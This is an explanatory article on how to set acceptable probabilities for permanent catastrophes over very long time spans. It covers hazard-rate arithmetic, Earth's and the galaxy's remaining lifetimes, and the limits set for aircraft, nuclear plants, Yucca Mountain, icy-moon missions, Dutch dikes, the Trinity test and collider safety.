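# Setting acceptable failure probabilities for rare catastrophes over very long horizons

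## What a failure probability over a very long time means

Engineers and regulators often limit how likely a dangerous failure may be, usually as a chance per year or per hour of operation. The dams, aircraft and reactors they apply these limits to run for decades, and when one fails, people survive to investigate. The task changes when a failure would be final and the thing at stake could last for millions or even trillions of years. Humanity is the usual example. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, gives another example, institutions run by AI systems that might pursue a fixed set of goals for that long. Over such spans, a yearly chance small enough to ignore in daily life can add up to near certainty, so a yearly limit means little without a stated number of years.

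A *total failure* is a catastrophe that permanently destroys everything the limit exists to protect. A *local failure* affects only one site or copy, and the others can be used to replace what was lost. Suppose a library keeps a copy of its records in each of ten cities. A fire in one city is a local failure, because librarians can restore the records from another city's copy. If all ten copies burn before anyone can replace them, the failure is total. Keeping extra copies is a form of *redundancy*, which means having more copies or components than the job needs so that some can fail without loss.

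The *hazard rate* is the chance of failure per unit of time, given survival so far. A machine that reaches its fiftieth year may have a high chance of breaking that year, even if few machines last that long. The *cumulative failure probability* is the chance of at least one total failure over the whole horizon. A *risk budget* is the cumulative failure probability that somebody accepts for that horizon and then divides among periods, sites and hazards. *Exposure* is the number of occasions for failure. A thousand sites that each run for a million years have an exposure of a billion site-years.

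### From a rate to a chance of survival

Take a hazard rate λ that never changes and a horizon of length T. Cut the horizon into n equal slices. In each slice the chance of failure, given survival up to that point, is about λT/n, so the chance of getting through the slice is about 1 − λT/n. Surviving the whole horizon means getting through every slice, and the chance of that is the product (1 − λT/n)^n. As the slices become finer, the product approaches

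S = exp(−λT)

where S is the probability of survival and exp(−λT) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −λT. The cumulative failure probability is whatever remains, 1 − exp(−λT).

NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the mean time to failure of a system with a constant hazard rate λ as 1/λ and the median as about 0.693/λ. Half of such systems therefore fail before they reach 70% of their average life. A long mean time to failure is less reassuring than it seems, since a system with a mean life of a billion years has only a 37% chance of lasting that long.

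The product λT is the expected number of failures. A total failure can happen only once, so in that case λT is the average number that would occur over time T if the world were restored after each one. The expected number and the probability of failure are nearly equal when both are small, but they diverge as λT grows.

| Expected failures, λT | Chance of at least one failure | Chance of survival |
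|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995% | 99.005% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 36.8% |
| 3 | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

The expected number of failures, λT, is higher than the probability of at least one failure because it counts every failure in a history, whereas the probability counts the history only once. When λT is 0.01, the chance of two failures is about one in 20,000, so the two figures hardly differ. When λT is 10, nearly every history contains several failures, and the probability is close to 100%. Adding up yearly risks therefore works well when the total is small, but beyond that range it overstates the probability and can eventually give a figure above one.

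If the risk of extinction is one in a million per century and stays constant for a billion years, or 10^7 centuries, the expected number of failures λT is 10^-6 × 10^7 = 10. The chance of survival is then exp(−10), about 0.005%, or one in 22,000. Multiplying the survival probabilities of all the centuries, (1 − 10^-6)^(10^7), gives the same answer to about five significant digits. The mean time to failure is a million centuries, or 100 million years, a tenth of the horizon.

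One in a million per century is still a very low risk by the standards of people who estimate existential risk. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, notes that many writers on the long-term future put the risk for this century at around 15 to 20%. At a constant 20% per century, humanity would have about a one in nine chance of surviving the next thousand years.

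Thorstad runs the billion-year calculation backwards, starting from a chance of survival and working out the per-century risk it requires. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that lowering the chance of existential catastrophe by one-millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least as much as saving a hundred million lives. His argument works only if this means cumulative risk, and a reduction of that size implies at least a one in 10^8 chance of surviving the full billion years. Thorstad calculates that even this chance requires a per-century risk of roughly 1.6 in a million. (His formula gives a figure nearer 1.84 in a million, which does not affect the point.) A tiny reduction in cumulative risk can therefore require an enormous reduction in risk per century.

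All of this assumes a constant rate. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, describes constant per-century risk as one of several restrictive assumptions in his simplest model, and later relaxes it. IEEE's engineering reference page *Hazard Function* gives the general formula, which replaces λT with the cumulative hazard, the running total of the hazard rate over time. The chance of surviving the whole period depends only on that total. Suppose humanity faces a 50% chance of extinction in the next thousand years and almost none afterwards. Its chance of lasting a billion years is then about 50%. Spread evenly, the same total comes to about seven in a hundred million per century, which doesn't match the risk in any actual century of that history. The arithmetic doesn't show whether risk can fall and stay low, a condition philosophers call existential security.

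### How long the horizons are

The example used a billion years because that is a common round figure for how long Earth will stay habitable. The Sun brightens as it ages, and the extra warmth threatens life directly. It may also speed up the weathering of rock, which draws carbon dioxide out of the air until plants starve. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) traces estimates of how long plants will last from 100 million years in a 1982 study to 900 million in a 1992 study. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) argues that weathering may respond only weakly to temperature, in which case plants would avoid starvation and last 1.6 to 1.86 billion years, until heat kills them.

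Haqq-Misra and Wolf used a three-dimensional climate model, while most earlier work had used much simpler ones, and reached a similar upper estimate of about 1.8 billion years. Their lower estimates, 1.35 billion years for starvation and 1.68 billion for heat, assume that plants tolerate less. The oceans will be lost at around the same time, though estimates from the climate models they cite differ by a factor of two. The Sun will swell into a red giant in about 5 billion years.

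A billion years therefore seems a reasonable figure for an Earth that nobody re-engineers, and perhaps a low one, but it is not a guaranteed minimum. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) finds that a lifespan above roughly a billion years is very likely across a wide range of assumptions about seafloor weathering. When volcanic outgassing varies at random, it finds only that the chance of a shorter lifespan stays below 50%. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) starts from the same billion-year figure and examines very large engineering projects that might extend it.

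For a civilisation that spreads beyond Earth, the natural horizon is the era in which galaxies still form stars. *A Dying Universe* (Adams and Laughlin, 1996) estimates its length from the supply of gas. A typical disc galaxy would use up its gas in 5 to 15 billion years at the present rate, but star formation slows as gas runs short, which extends the estimate to between 120 and 350 billion years. Dying stars also return some of their gas, a little more falls in from outside, and star formation may slow more steeply than the simple estimate assumes. These corrections raise the estimate to between 10^12 and 10^14 years. The smallest stars burn for about 10^13 years, so starlight and star formation end at roughly the same time.

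Later work has not narrowed the estimate much. *Cosmology of self-replicating universes in black holes* (2024) uses the shorter range of 10^12 to 10^13 years. *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation* (2024) describes arguments about these timescales as fairly uncertain, and its model has no end date for star formation.

What counts as safe depends heavily on the horizon. A hazard rate of one in 10^11 per year gives a cumulative failure probability of about 1% over a billion years. Over 10^12 years the same rate gives ten expected failures, and over 10^14 years a thousand. Keeping the cumulative probability to 1% for the whole era of star formation requires a rate between one in 10^14 and one in 10^16 per year. The range spans a factor of 100 entirely because astronomers are uncertain how long the gas that forms stars will last.

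### Where failures come from

A single hazard rate can combine causes that behave very differently. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, classifies faults in computer systems by several criteria, including whether nature or people caused the fault and whether anyone meant harm. For a long-horizon target, a coarser division into random errors, design mistakes and deliberate acts is enough.

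A *random error* is an undirected physical fault, such as radiation flipping a memory bit. Random errors fit the survival formula best. The formula holds when events arrive at a constant rate and each one can trigger a failure, and NIST gives the arrival of cosmic-ray particles as an example of a natural process with a constant rate.

A design mistake does not occur at a rate in the same sense, because it is present from the first day in every copy that shares the design. It causes no failure until particular conditions occur. A bridge that cannot withstand a certain wind has that flaw even if the wind does not come for a century. One can assign a yearly chance to the wind, but a thousand calm years would provide little evidence about whether the bridge could withstand it.

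Deliberate acts fit the formula worst. A saboteur looks for the weakest point, waits for the worst moment and may strike several places on the same day. The chance of sabotage depends on what people want and know, so it can change when they learn how the safeguards work.

The distinction matters so much because of *independence*. Two events are independent when the outcome of one does not change the odds of the other. If ten fair dice are rolled separately, the chance that all of them show a six is one in six multiplied by itself ten times, or about one in 60 million. If the dice are glued together in a row with their sixes facing the same way, the chance is one in six. Each die is still fair, so checking the results of one die at a time would not reveal the problem. Any calculation that multiplies small chances together to reach a minute one relies on independence. Forethought considers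 this a fair assumption for small hardware errors but not for larger disturbances, such as a meteor that hits a computer and damages all its bits at once. When one event or flaw defeats several supposedly independent safeguards together, engineers call it a *common-cause failure*.

### The target, the estimate and the achieved rate

People who discuss very small failure probabilities can easily misunderstand each other, because the same figure may be a target, an estimate or an achieved rate. The target is a decision about how much risk to allow. The estimate is calculated from data about parts and assumptions about how they fail. The achieved rate is the hazard rate that the finished system has, whether or not anyone knows it.

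Suppose the designers of an archive set a target of at most a 1 in 10^22 chance of total failure per year. Using measured rates of memory errors and assuming that the copies fail independently, they calculate a chance of 1 in 10^25, a thousand times lower than the target. But every copy runs the same clock routine, and a flaw in that routine will erase the memory on a particular date thirty thousand years from now. In that year the achieved hazard rate is close to one. The designers' calculation may still be correct for random errors, which were all it covered.

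It is unclear what an achieved rate means for something that exists only once, such as Earth, because we can't observe many copies and count how many survive. Forethought proposes using the forecast that an extremely well-informed observer would make after watching millions of civilisations similar to ours, with things like the weather still treated as random. This falls between a purely personal degree of belief and a fully objective chance. No such observer is available, so people have to work from indirect evidence, including *precursors*, which are partial failures that someone caught but that show how close a full failure is.

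The definition allows a person to be unsure about the rate. In Forethought's example, someone may think it 50% likely that an institution is very stable, meaning that the well-informed observer would give it a very high chance of lasting. If this person also expects an institution without such stability to fail within the horizon, they should report a cumulative failure probability of about 50%, however small the calculated probability is for the stable case. This doubt is an example of *model uncertainty*, the chance that the argument or calculation behind a probability is wrong.

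## Numerical limits that other fields have set for rare disasters

Regulators and scientific bodies have set numerical limits for rare disasters since the 1960s. British aviation officials started from an accident rate, and US nuclear officials started from the risks that people already face. The committee that tries to keep Earth's microbes off other worlds adopted its figure in 1964 and left no record of why. None of the limits described here started from how long something ought to survive. The limits come in different units, so a smaller number is not necessarily a stricter limit.

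### Aircraft systems

The best-known limit in aviation is one in a billion (10^-9) per flight hour. It applies to each *catastrophic failure condition*, meaning a fault or combination of faults that would kill several people and normally destroy the aircraft. The current US guidance, the Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), uses probability terms that match those in the European guidance, AMC 25.1309. Milder failures may happen more often, up to about once in a thousand flight hours for one that only slightly increases the crew's workload.

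The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde. British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused 10% of them. All systems together should therefore cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours. To check that total, engineers would have had to analyse every hazard and add up the results, which the officials considered impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions in its systems, and gave each an equal share:

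10^-6 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

The 10% and the hundred were both rough guesses. If an aircraft had a thousand such conditions, each could meet its limit while the total reached 10^-6, the entire accident rate that the calculation started from. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the same derivation for a typical large aircraft and reports that European regulators plan to apply 10^-9 to small electric aircraft that carry passengers over crowded areas.

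In words, the FAA's standard is that nobody should expect the condition to occur during the entire life of all aircraft of one type. If a type flies 100 million hours in total, a single condition exactly at the limit has about a 10% chance of ever occurring, which fits that description fairly well. A hundred such conditions would be expected to cause ten accidents, so the standard works only if most conditions are far below the limit. The FAA has kept its figures because aircraft designed under this system have had an acceptable safety record, but it does not treat them as goals for the accident rate.

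The FAA also applies the number only to "statistically controllable" hazards, which are largely the random errors of the previous section. It does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on pilots' mistakes. For design mistakes in complex systems, where nobody can test every state, it relies on a disciplined development process. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely a manufacturer calculates that failure to be. A calculated 10^-9 is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. These rules offer some protection against the problem in the archive example, where the calculation was correct for random errors but did not cover the flaw that mattered.

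The limit is approximate even within its scope. Data on component failures are seldom precise, so the FAA words the limit as "on the order of" 10^-9 and may accept a result up to three times higher.

### Nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's policy statement on safety goals compares the risk from a nuclear power plant with the other risks its neighbours face. The commission published the statement in 1983, evaluated it, and issued a final version in 1986 with two health objectives. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from other accidents. For the population nearby, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. The statement was not binding, though it influenced later regulatory decisions. The 0.1% was a judgement, and many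 industry commenters had preferred 1%.

To check a plant against these objectives directly, an analyst has to follow an accident from the first broken part to the dose a neighbour receives, so engineers often use goals for two events earlier in the accident. *Core damage* means that the reactor's fuel overheats and begins to break down. A *large early release* means that a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can leave. The usual US benchmarks are one in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and one in 100,000 per reactor-year for a large early release.

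A simple calculation shows how these benchmarks relate to the health objectives. If one person in 2,000 dies in an accident each year, the objective for prompt deaths is one in 2 million per year. A plant that meets the release benchmark also meets this objective if a release gives a nearby person no more than a 5% chance of prompt death. If one person in 500 dies of cancer each year, the cancer objective is one in 500,000 per year. A plant that meets the core-damage benchmark also meets this objective if core damage gives a neighbour no more than a 2% chance of a fatal cancer.

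This approach at least gives a reason for the number, but it limits only the risk to each person and doesn't account for how many people would die together, which is most of what matters in a total failure. If an accident would kill everyone within ten miles, each resident faces the same risk whether ten people or ten million live there. The objectives also count only deaths from radiation and prompt injury. An accident that forces people out of a region for years, as the one at Fukushima did in 2011, could satisfy both objectives.

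### Radioactive waste

A waste repository has to work for far longer than any aircraft or reactor. In 2001, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a standard for the proposed repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The standard limited the yearly radiation dose to a person living nearby to 15 millirem for 10,000 years.

In 2004 a federal appeals court rejected the standard's 10,000-year time limit because it was inconsistent with the National Academy of Sciences' 1995 advice to limit exposure at the time of peak risk. The EPA notes that the court did not find the standard too weak within that period. But the highest doses might come later, once containers had corroded and water had carried their contents away, so a repository that leaked only after 10,000 years could have passed the test.

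The EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) kept the 15-millirem limit for the first 10,000 years and added a limit of 100 millirem per year from then until a million years after disposal. The agency treated a million years as the end of the period in which the site's geology would be stable.

According to the NRC's *Implementation of a Dose Standard After 10,000 Years* (2009), the EPA first proposed a looser limit of 350 millirem for the later period. It also wanted regulators to judge compliance in that period by the median of the projected doses, while keeping the mean for the first 10,000 years. The choice of average can matter as much as the limit. If 60 out of 100 computer projections give a dose of 10 millirem and the other 40 give 1,000, the median is 10 millirem, well within any of these limits, but the mean is 406.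 The median does not reflect the size of a disaster that appears in fewer than half of the projections.

A repository has no single moment of failure. Containers leak at different times, and the harm depends on how much material reaches people. If the EPA had required a single probability that the repository would survive, somebody would first have had to decide how much leakage counted as failure. A dose limit avoids that decision because every leak counts in proportion to the dose it causes. A limit on risk to individuals would also avoid it, and the Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain* notes that the Academy had recommended one instead of a limit on doses or releases.

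The same Academy study found no scientific basis for predicting how people will behave thousands of years from now. The EPA dealt with part of this problem by defining a hypothetical person, the "reasonably maximally exposed individual", and applying the limit to that person's dose. That dose can be calculated even though no one knows who will live near the mountain or what they will do there.

Analysts also need a cutoff for which possible events to consider. Under the EPA's rule, reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2025), they leave out events with less than a 1 in 100 million chance of occurring per year, or about 1 in 10,000 over the first 10,000 years. The cutoff applies to each event separately, so it does not limit the combined risk from everything left out. For ten independent events just below the cutoff, the chance that at least one occurs is about 0.1% over 10,000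 years and nearly 10% over a million.

### Planetary protection

Some moons of Jupiter and Saturn have oceans under their ice. A spacecraft that carried living microbes into one of these oceans could ruin the search for life there, perhaps permanently. Under the voluntary policy of the international Committee on Space Research (COSPAR, 2026), a mission to an icy world must keep the probability of introducing a viable Earth organism into a habitable environment below one in 10,000 (10^-4) over 1,000 years. The policy now defines a habitable environment by temperature, because no known Earth organism can reproduce below −28°C.

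The calculation has two stages. Mission planners first estimate the chance that any part of the spacecraft will reach ice or water above that temperature. If the chance is below 10^-4, the mission is exempt from the stricter requirements. One study of Jupiter's moon Ganymede found that material from a crash would take at least 7,000 years to reach ice or water that warm, which is beyond the 1,000-year horizon. The same argument would fail with a 10,000-year horizon. Europa and Enceladus may have shallow water or plumes, so COSPAR expects their missions to need the second stage, in which planners estimate how many microbes would survive the journey.

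The most thorough examination of the 10^-4 figure is the National Research Council's *Assessment of Planetary Protection Requirements for Spacecraft Missions* (2012). Its committee traced the figure to a 1964 COSPAR resolution, found no recorded rationale, and could not produce a quantitative one of its own. The committee considered requiring that spacecraft be less likely to contaminate a moon than meteorites carrying microbes from Earth, which would have been less arbitrary but might have ruled out exploration. It kept 10^-4 because the figure was conservative, earlier missions had met it, and a new number would have complicated the more serious argument over methods.

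The later committee described its choice of a 1,000-year horizon as arbitrary. A National Academies report on Europa from 2000 had called for protection over an open-ended period, but the committee thought this would lead to improvised solutions that differed between missions. It considered a century too short for outer-planet missions, which take decades, and thought technology was changing too quickly to plan soundly for 10,000 years.

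A longer horizon allows more missions, and the National Research Council required that the number of missions to a body, multiplied by the contamination limit for each, stay below one. One mission per decade for 1,000 years makes 100 missions. If each has a limit of 0.0001, the expected number of contaminations is 0.01, which is close to a risk budget of 1% per moon. The Council's condition is much weaker, since an expected number just under one would allow about a 63% chance of at least one contamination.

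The method for showing that a mission meets the limit goes back to papers by Carl Sagan and Sidney Coleman in 1965 and 1966. In the version from the 2000 Europa report, the calculation starts with N0, the number of living cells on the spacecraft before launch, and multiplies it by a chain of factors:

N = N0 × F1 × F2 × F3 × F4 × F5 × F6 × F7

F1 corrects for cells that do not grow in laboratory tests. F2 is the fraction left after cleaning, F3 the fraction that survives the cruise through space, and F4 the fraction that survives radiation near Europa. F5 is the chance of landing where material can move down through the ice, F6 the fraction that gets buried, and F7 the chance that an organism survives and multiplies. The report's example for four classes of microbe gives a total of 3.8 × 10^-5, which is below the limit.

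The 2012 National Academies committee objected that most of these factors are not independent. Suppose the cruise kills all but one in a thousand microbes, and radiation near Europa would kill all but one in a thousand of a fresh batch. Multiplying the two rates gives one survivor in a million. But if the microbes that survive the cruise are the ones that resist radiation, most of them may survive the radiation near Europa too, and the true survival rate could be close to one in a thousand.

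Dependence can also make the calculated risk too high. All the microbes on a spacecraft land in the same place. Suppose a million survive the journey and the spacecraft has a one in a billion chance of landing at an active site. The expected number of microbes delivered to such a site is 0.001, ten times the limit, but the chance of delivering any is one in a billion. The limit applies to a probability, but the formula calculates an expected number, which can be much larger when failures occur together.

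Even if the factors were independent, some of their values would still be unknown. NASA's standard test counts heat-resistant spores that grow in a dish, and microbiologists have grown fewer than 1% of the kinds of microbe found in nature. The committee argued that an error of three or four orders of magnitude in the initial count would carry through to the final probability. In the Europa example, that probability was below the limit by a factor of less than three. Planners can also add factors to the chain, and each added survival fraction can only lower the result. NASA's Juno mission to Jupiter met the standard only after its planners included the chance that microbes would survive a high-speed crash into Europa.

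The National Research Council committee therefore advised against multiplying probabilities unless data firmly establish the value, variation and independence of every factor. It proposed seven yes-or-no questions instead, such as whether current data indicate that the destination lacks liquid water or an accessible source of chemical energy. One yes would exempt a mission from the strictest measures. If every answer were no, engineers would have to heat the whole spacecraft above 110°C for 30 hours.

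This removes the long multiplication, but scientists still have to agree on how much evidence justifies a yes. To answer one of the seven questions, they must also estimate whether the chance of the spacecraft touching a habitable environment within 1,000 years is below 10^-4. The committee had more confidence in this kind of estimate because it depends mainly on where the spacecraft lands and how active the surface is.

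COSPAR did not adopt the advice in full, and its 2026 policy still lists factors such as cruise survival for planners to assess. The *Europa Clipper Planetary Protection Probabilistic Risk Assessment Summary* (2024) describes another response to the criticism, a model in which the factors can depend on one another. This model addresses the overlap between microbial deaths during the cruise and near Europa, but it cannot supply missing data about the microbes on board.

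### From short exposures to a billion years

| Field | Limit | Unit | Horizon | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft systems | 10^-9 for each catastrophic failure condition | Per flight hour | Life of the aircraft type | Past accident rate, 10% share for systems, an assumed hundred conditions |
| Nuclear health objectives | 0.1% of other accident and cancer risks | Risk to people near a plant | While the plant operates | Comparison with everyday risks |
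| Nuclear core damage | 10^-4 | Per reactor-year | While the plant operates | Keeps cancer risk within its health objective |
| Nuclear large early release | 10^-5 | Per reactor-year | While the plant operates | Keeps prompt deaths within their health objective |
| Yucca Mountain dose | 15 millirem, later 100 millirem | Per year, to one hypothetical person | First 10,000 years, then up to a million | Protection extended to cover peak risk |
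| Yucca Mountain event screening | Events below 10^-8 left out | Per year, for each event | First 10,000 years | Equals about 10^-4 over 10,000 years |
| Contamination of an icy world | 10^-4 | Per mission | 1,000 years | Precedent from 1964 with no recorded rationale |

The aviation limit looks like one of the strictest in the table partly because it is stated per hour, a very short unit. A year has about 8,766 hours, so a system that ran continuously for a billion years with a failure rate of exactly 10^-9 per hour would be expected to fail about 8,766 times. Its mean time to failure would be roughly 114,000 years, and its chance of surviving the whole period would be exp(−8,766), or about 10^-3807.

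The Yucca Mountain threshold is better suited to a billion-year horizon but still far too loose. It lets analysts leave an event with a yearly chance of 10^-8 out of a 10,000-year assessment. Over a billion years, such an event would be expected to occur ten times, and the chance that it happens at least once is 99.995%.

A cumulative failure probability of 1% over a billion years requires a hazard rate of about 10^-11 per year, as calculated in the previous section. That rate is a thousand times lower than the screening threshold and nearly 900,000 times lower than the aviation limit when both are expressed per year.

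Limits on total failure are hard to set not only because the exposure is longer, but also because there is no record of past total failures to base them on and nobody will be able to tighten them after the first one. The FAA, by contrast, can defend a figure based on 1960s guesses by pointing to the decades of aircraft service since then.

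## How much total risk to accept

Because there is no record of past total failures, anyone who sets a risk budget needs to base the number on something else. One approach spends money on safety until further reductions in risk are no longer worth the cost. Another sets a maximum risk and forbids anything above it. British safety law often sets no number and requires people to reduce a risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

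### Weighing the cost of safety against the loss

Suppose a total failure would cost V. If p is the cumulative failure probability, the expected loss is pV. Suppose also that dividing p by e, about 2.718, always costs the same amount k, however small p already is. Redundancy can work this way: if copies of an archive fail independently, each extra copy multiplies the chance of losing them all by the same fraction. Getting from certain failure down to p takes ln(1/p) of these cuts, where ln is the natural logarithm, so the total to minimise is

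C(p) = k ln(1/p) + pV

The slope of this curve is −k/p + V. It is zero when

p = k/V

and the total rises on either side of that point. If k is one ten-billionth of V, the best p is 10^-10. Reaching it takes about 23 cuts, which cost 2.3 × 10^-9 of V, and the remaining expected loss is 10^-10 of V. The total is about 2.4 × 10^-9 of V, nearly all of it spent on protection.

The acceptable total risk is small because reducing it costs little compared with the loss from a catastrophe. It is above zero because each further cut costs the same but saves less, and reaching zero would take infinitely many cuts. At p = 10^-10, the expected loss is exactly k, so another cut would cost k but save only 63% of k.

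| Failure probability p | Cost of protection | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-8 | 18.4k | 100k | 118.4k |
| 10^-9 | 20.7k | 10k | 30.7k |
| 10^-10 | 23.0k | 1k | 24.0k |
| 10^-11 | 25.3k | 0.1k | 25.4k |
| 10^-12 | 27.6k | 0.01k | 27.6k |

A target that is too strict raises the total much less than one that is too lax. A target ten times stricter than the best one adds 6%, while one ten times looser adds 28% and one a hundred times looser makes the total almost five times as large. This asymmetry helps when V is uncertain. If V were a million times larger, the best total would rise only from 24k to 38k.

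If V has no upper bound, k/V has no lower limit above zero. If V is infinite, every p above zero gives an infinite expected loss, so the formula cannot rank a one in ten chance of failure as worse than a one in 10^22 chance. To get an answer, the analyst has to limit the horizon or the amount at stake, or discount later losses.

### The Dutch dikes

This reasoning goes back to a flood that killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands on 1 February 1953. Until a few decades earlier, Dutch engineers had built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record. In 1939 the engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder found that the yearly chance of a tide above a given height fell exponentially as the height increased, with no sign of an upper limit. No dike could therefore be perfectly safe, and after the 1953 flood the government's Delta Commission had to decide how high to build the dikes.

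In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, van Dantzig (1956) looked for the dike height that minimised the cost of building plus the expected cost of future floods. In his simplest version, each extra metre costs the same and divides the chance of a flood by the same factor, so each e-fold cut in that chance costs a fixed amount, k. The best p is again k/V, but p is now a yearly probability and V is the present value of losing everything behind the dike every year for ever.

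TU Delft's *Optimization Example*, a textbook page, works through the commission's figures for South Holland. Each extra 33 centimetres of dike height divided the chance of a flood by e. At 40.1 million guilders per metre, the cost of that increase, k, is about 13.2 million guilders. One flood would cost 24.2 billion guilders. At a net discount rate of 1.5% a year, the present value of losing that amount every year forever, V, is about 1.6 trillion guilders. Dividing k by V gives a flood probability of about 8 × 10^-6 a year, or one flood in 125,000 years.

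The Dutch government instead chose one in 10,000 as the yearly chance that the water would rise above the level the dikes were designed for, which is not quite the chance of a flood. *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* (Eijgenraam, 2006) reports that the commission guessed floods would be 12.5 times rarer than that, which would bring the yearly chance of a flood back to one in 125,000. Van Dantzig thought the legal level was far too low. The guess also proved too optimistic, because dikes can fail before water flows over the top. TU Delft reports that river dikes designed for a water level expected once in 1,250 years often had about a one in 100 chance of failing each year, which is about twelve times the design figure. The commission had expected the chance of failure to be lower than the design figure.

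Since 2017 the Dutch standards have limited the probability of flooding itself. STOWA, the research foundation of the Dutch water authorities, lists six classes, from one in 300 to one in 100,000 per year, with stricter limits where a flood would do more harm. The standards still depend partly on the cost calculation. *Risk-Aware Updating of Reliability Standards for Flood Defences* (den Heijer, van Gelder and Kok, 2025) adapted van Dantzig's formula to changing conditions and found that the results agreed well with the economic calculations behind the new standards for 73 stretches of dike.

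The dikes also show how the formula can fail. Van Dantzig allowed for economic growth by subtracting the growth rate from the interest rate, so V is finite only while the interest rate is higher than the growth rate. Eijgenraam points out that Dutch growth averaged about 3.8% over the next 50 years, only 0.2 percentage points below an interest rate of 4%. With that gap, van Dantzig's formula would have given a much higher initial dike, and with no gap it would have had no finite answer.

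Eijgenraam holds the expected yearly loss within a fixed range and lets later generations raise the dikes as the country gets richer. The probability of a flood then falls over time, and the total cost stays finite even if growth outpaces interest. This works because a flooded country can rebuild. A total failure would also take away all the wealth later generations would have created, so if growth keeps up with the interest rate forever, V is infinite again.

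Van Dantzig saw part of this problem when he sketched a curve of the loss against the area flooded. The curve jumps at some unknown point where the country no longer has the resources to reclaim its land, and levels off where the nation can no longer exist. He wrote that nothing more could be said about the curve at the time. He also doubted whether expected value was the right basis for the decision, because there might be too few comparable risks for the results to average out. This doubt is stronger for a total failure, because it can happen only once.

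Van Dantzig tried doubling the material loss to account for deaths. He put this at about 100,000 guilders for each person who died in 1953, which he thought was far more than anyone would accept as a general norm. (His own figures for the flood give roughly a million guilders per death, which strengthens his point.) Any sum that seemed acceptable would hardly have changed the height of the dikes, since doubling the material loss adds only 23 centimetres with the figures for South Holland. He concluded that scientists could not settle which multiplier to use and that the choice belonged to the responsible authorities.

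The assumption of a constant k is also only an approximation. A higher dike needs a broader base, and the engineering data that Eijgenraam used show costs rising faster than height. If his figure for central Holland is combined with van Dantzig's flood curve, each tenfold cut in probability makes the next about 80% more expensive. Suppose the price of safety in the earlier example rose in the same way, so that an e-fold cut cost k when p was close to one and k × p^(-1/4) after that. The best p would then satisfy

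k × p^(-1/4) = pV

which gives p = (k/V)^(4/5), or 10^-8 instead of 10^-10. The total cost would be about twenty times higher. If part of the risk could not be reduced at any price, the result would be worse still. With an irreducible chance of one in a million, it would still pay to cut the rest to 10^-10, but the accepted total would stay at one in a million.

### Fixed ceilings

The Dutch also set a limit on individual risk, separate from this calculation. Under the Delta Programme, the national flood-protection programme, by 2050 nobody behind the dikes should face more than a one in 100,000 yearly chance of dying in a flood. People in a thinly populated area get this protection even if it costs more than their property is worth. The Expertise Network for Flood Protection's *Fundamentals of Flood Protection* (2017) describes how safe is safe enough as a social and political question that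 no calculation can answer.

Like the US nuclear health objectives, the Dutch ceiling limits only the risk to each person, so it does little to prevent an event that kills everyone. A one in 100,000 yearly chance of such an event would satisfy the ceiling, but the mean time to extinction would be only 100,000 years.

The best-known ceiling on the risk of destroying everything dates from the first atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the explosion might fuse nitrogen in the air and ignite the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, calculated that this was incredibly unlikely, as he recalled in an interview in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015). Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory, discussed the episode with the novelist Pearl Buck for a 1959 magazine article. According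 to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003), Compton said he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives the same limit, but Horgan gives one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

There was probably no such calculation. Kent found no probability in the Los Alamos report on the question, and nothing from which to derive one. Bethe wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been no chance of igniting the atmosphere. In 2000 Bethe suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up. Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, since Compton never corrected the article. If so, the number is evidence of what risk one senior scientist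 thought tolerable during a world war, but not of the actual danger. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three in a million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

Kent did a similar multiplication for a particle collider. Before the Brookhaven laboratory in the United States started its heavy-ion collider, two groups of physicists examined whether it could create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the whole Earth into a different kind of matter. Both groups had theoretical reasons to think this was impossible, and they also used the survival of the Moon and the stars to put upper bounds on the risk. Dar and colleagues gave a bound of 2 × 10^-8 for the collider's ten-year life and called it "safe and stringent". Busza and colleagues wrote that bounds as weak as about one in 10,000 left a comfortable margin of error, but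 withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it.

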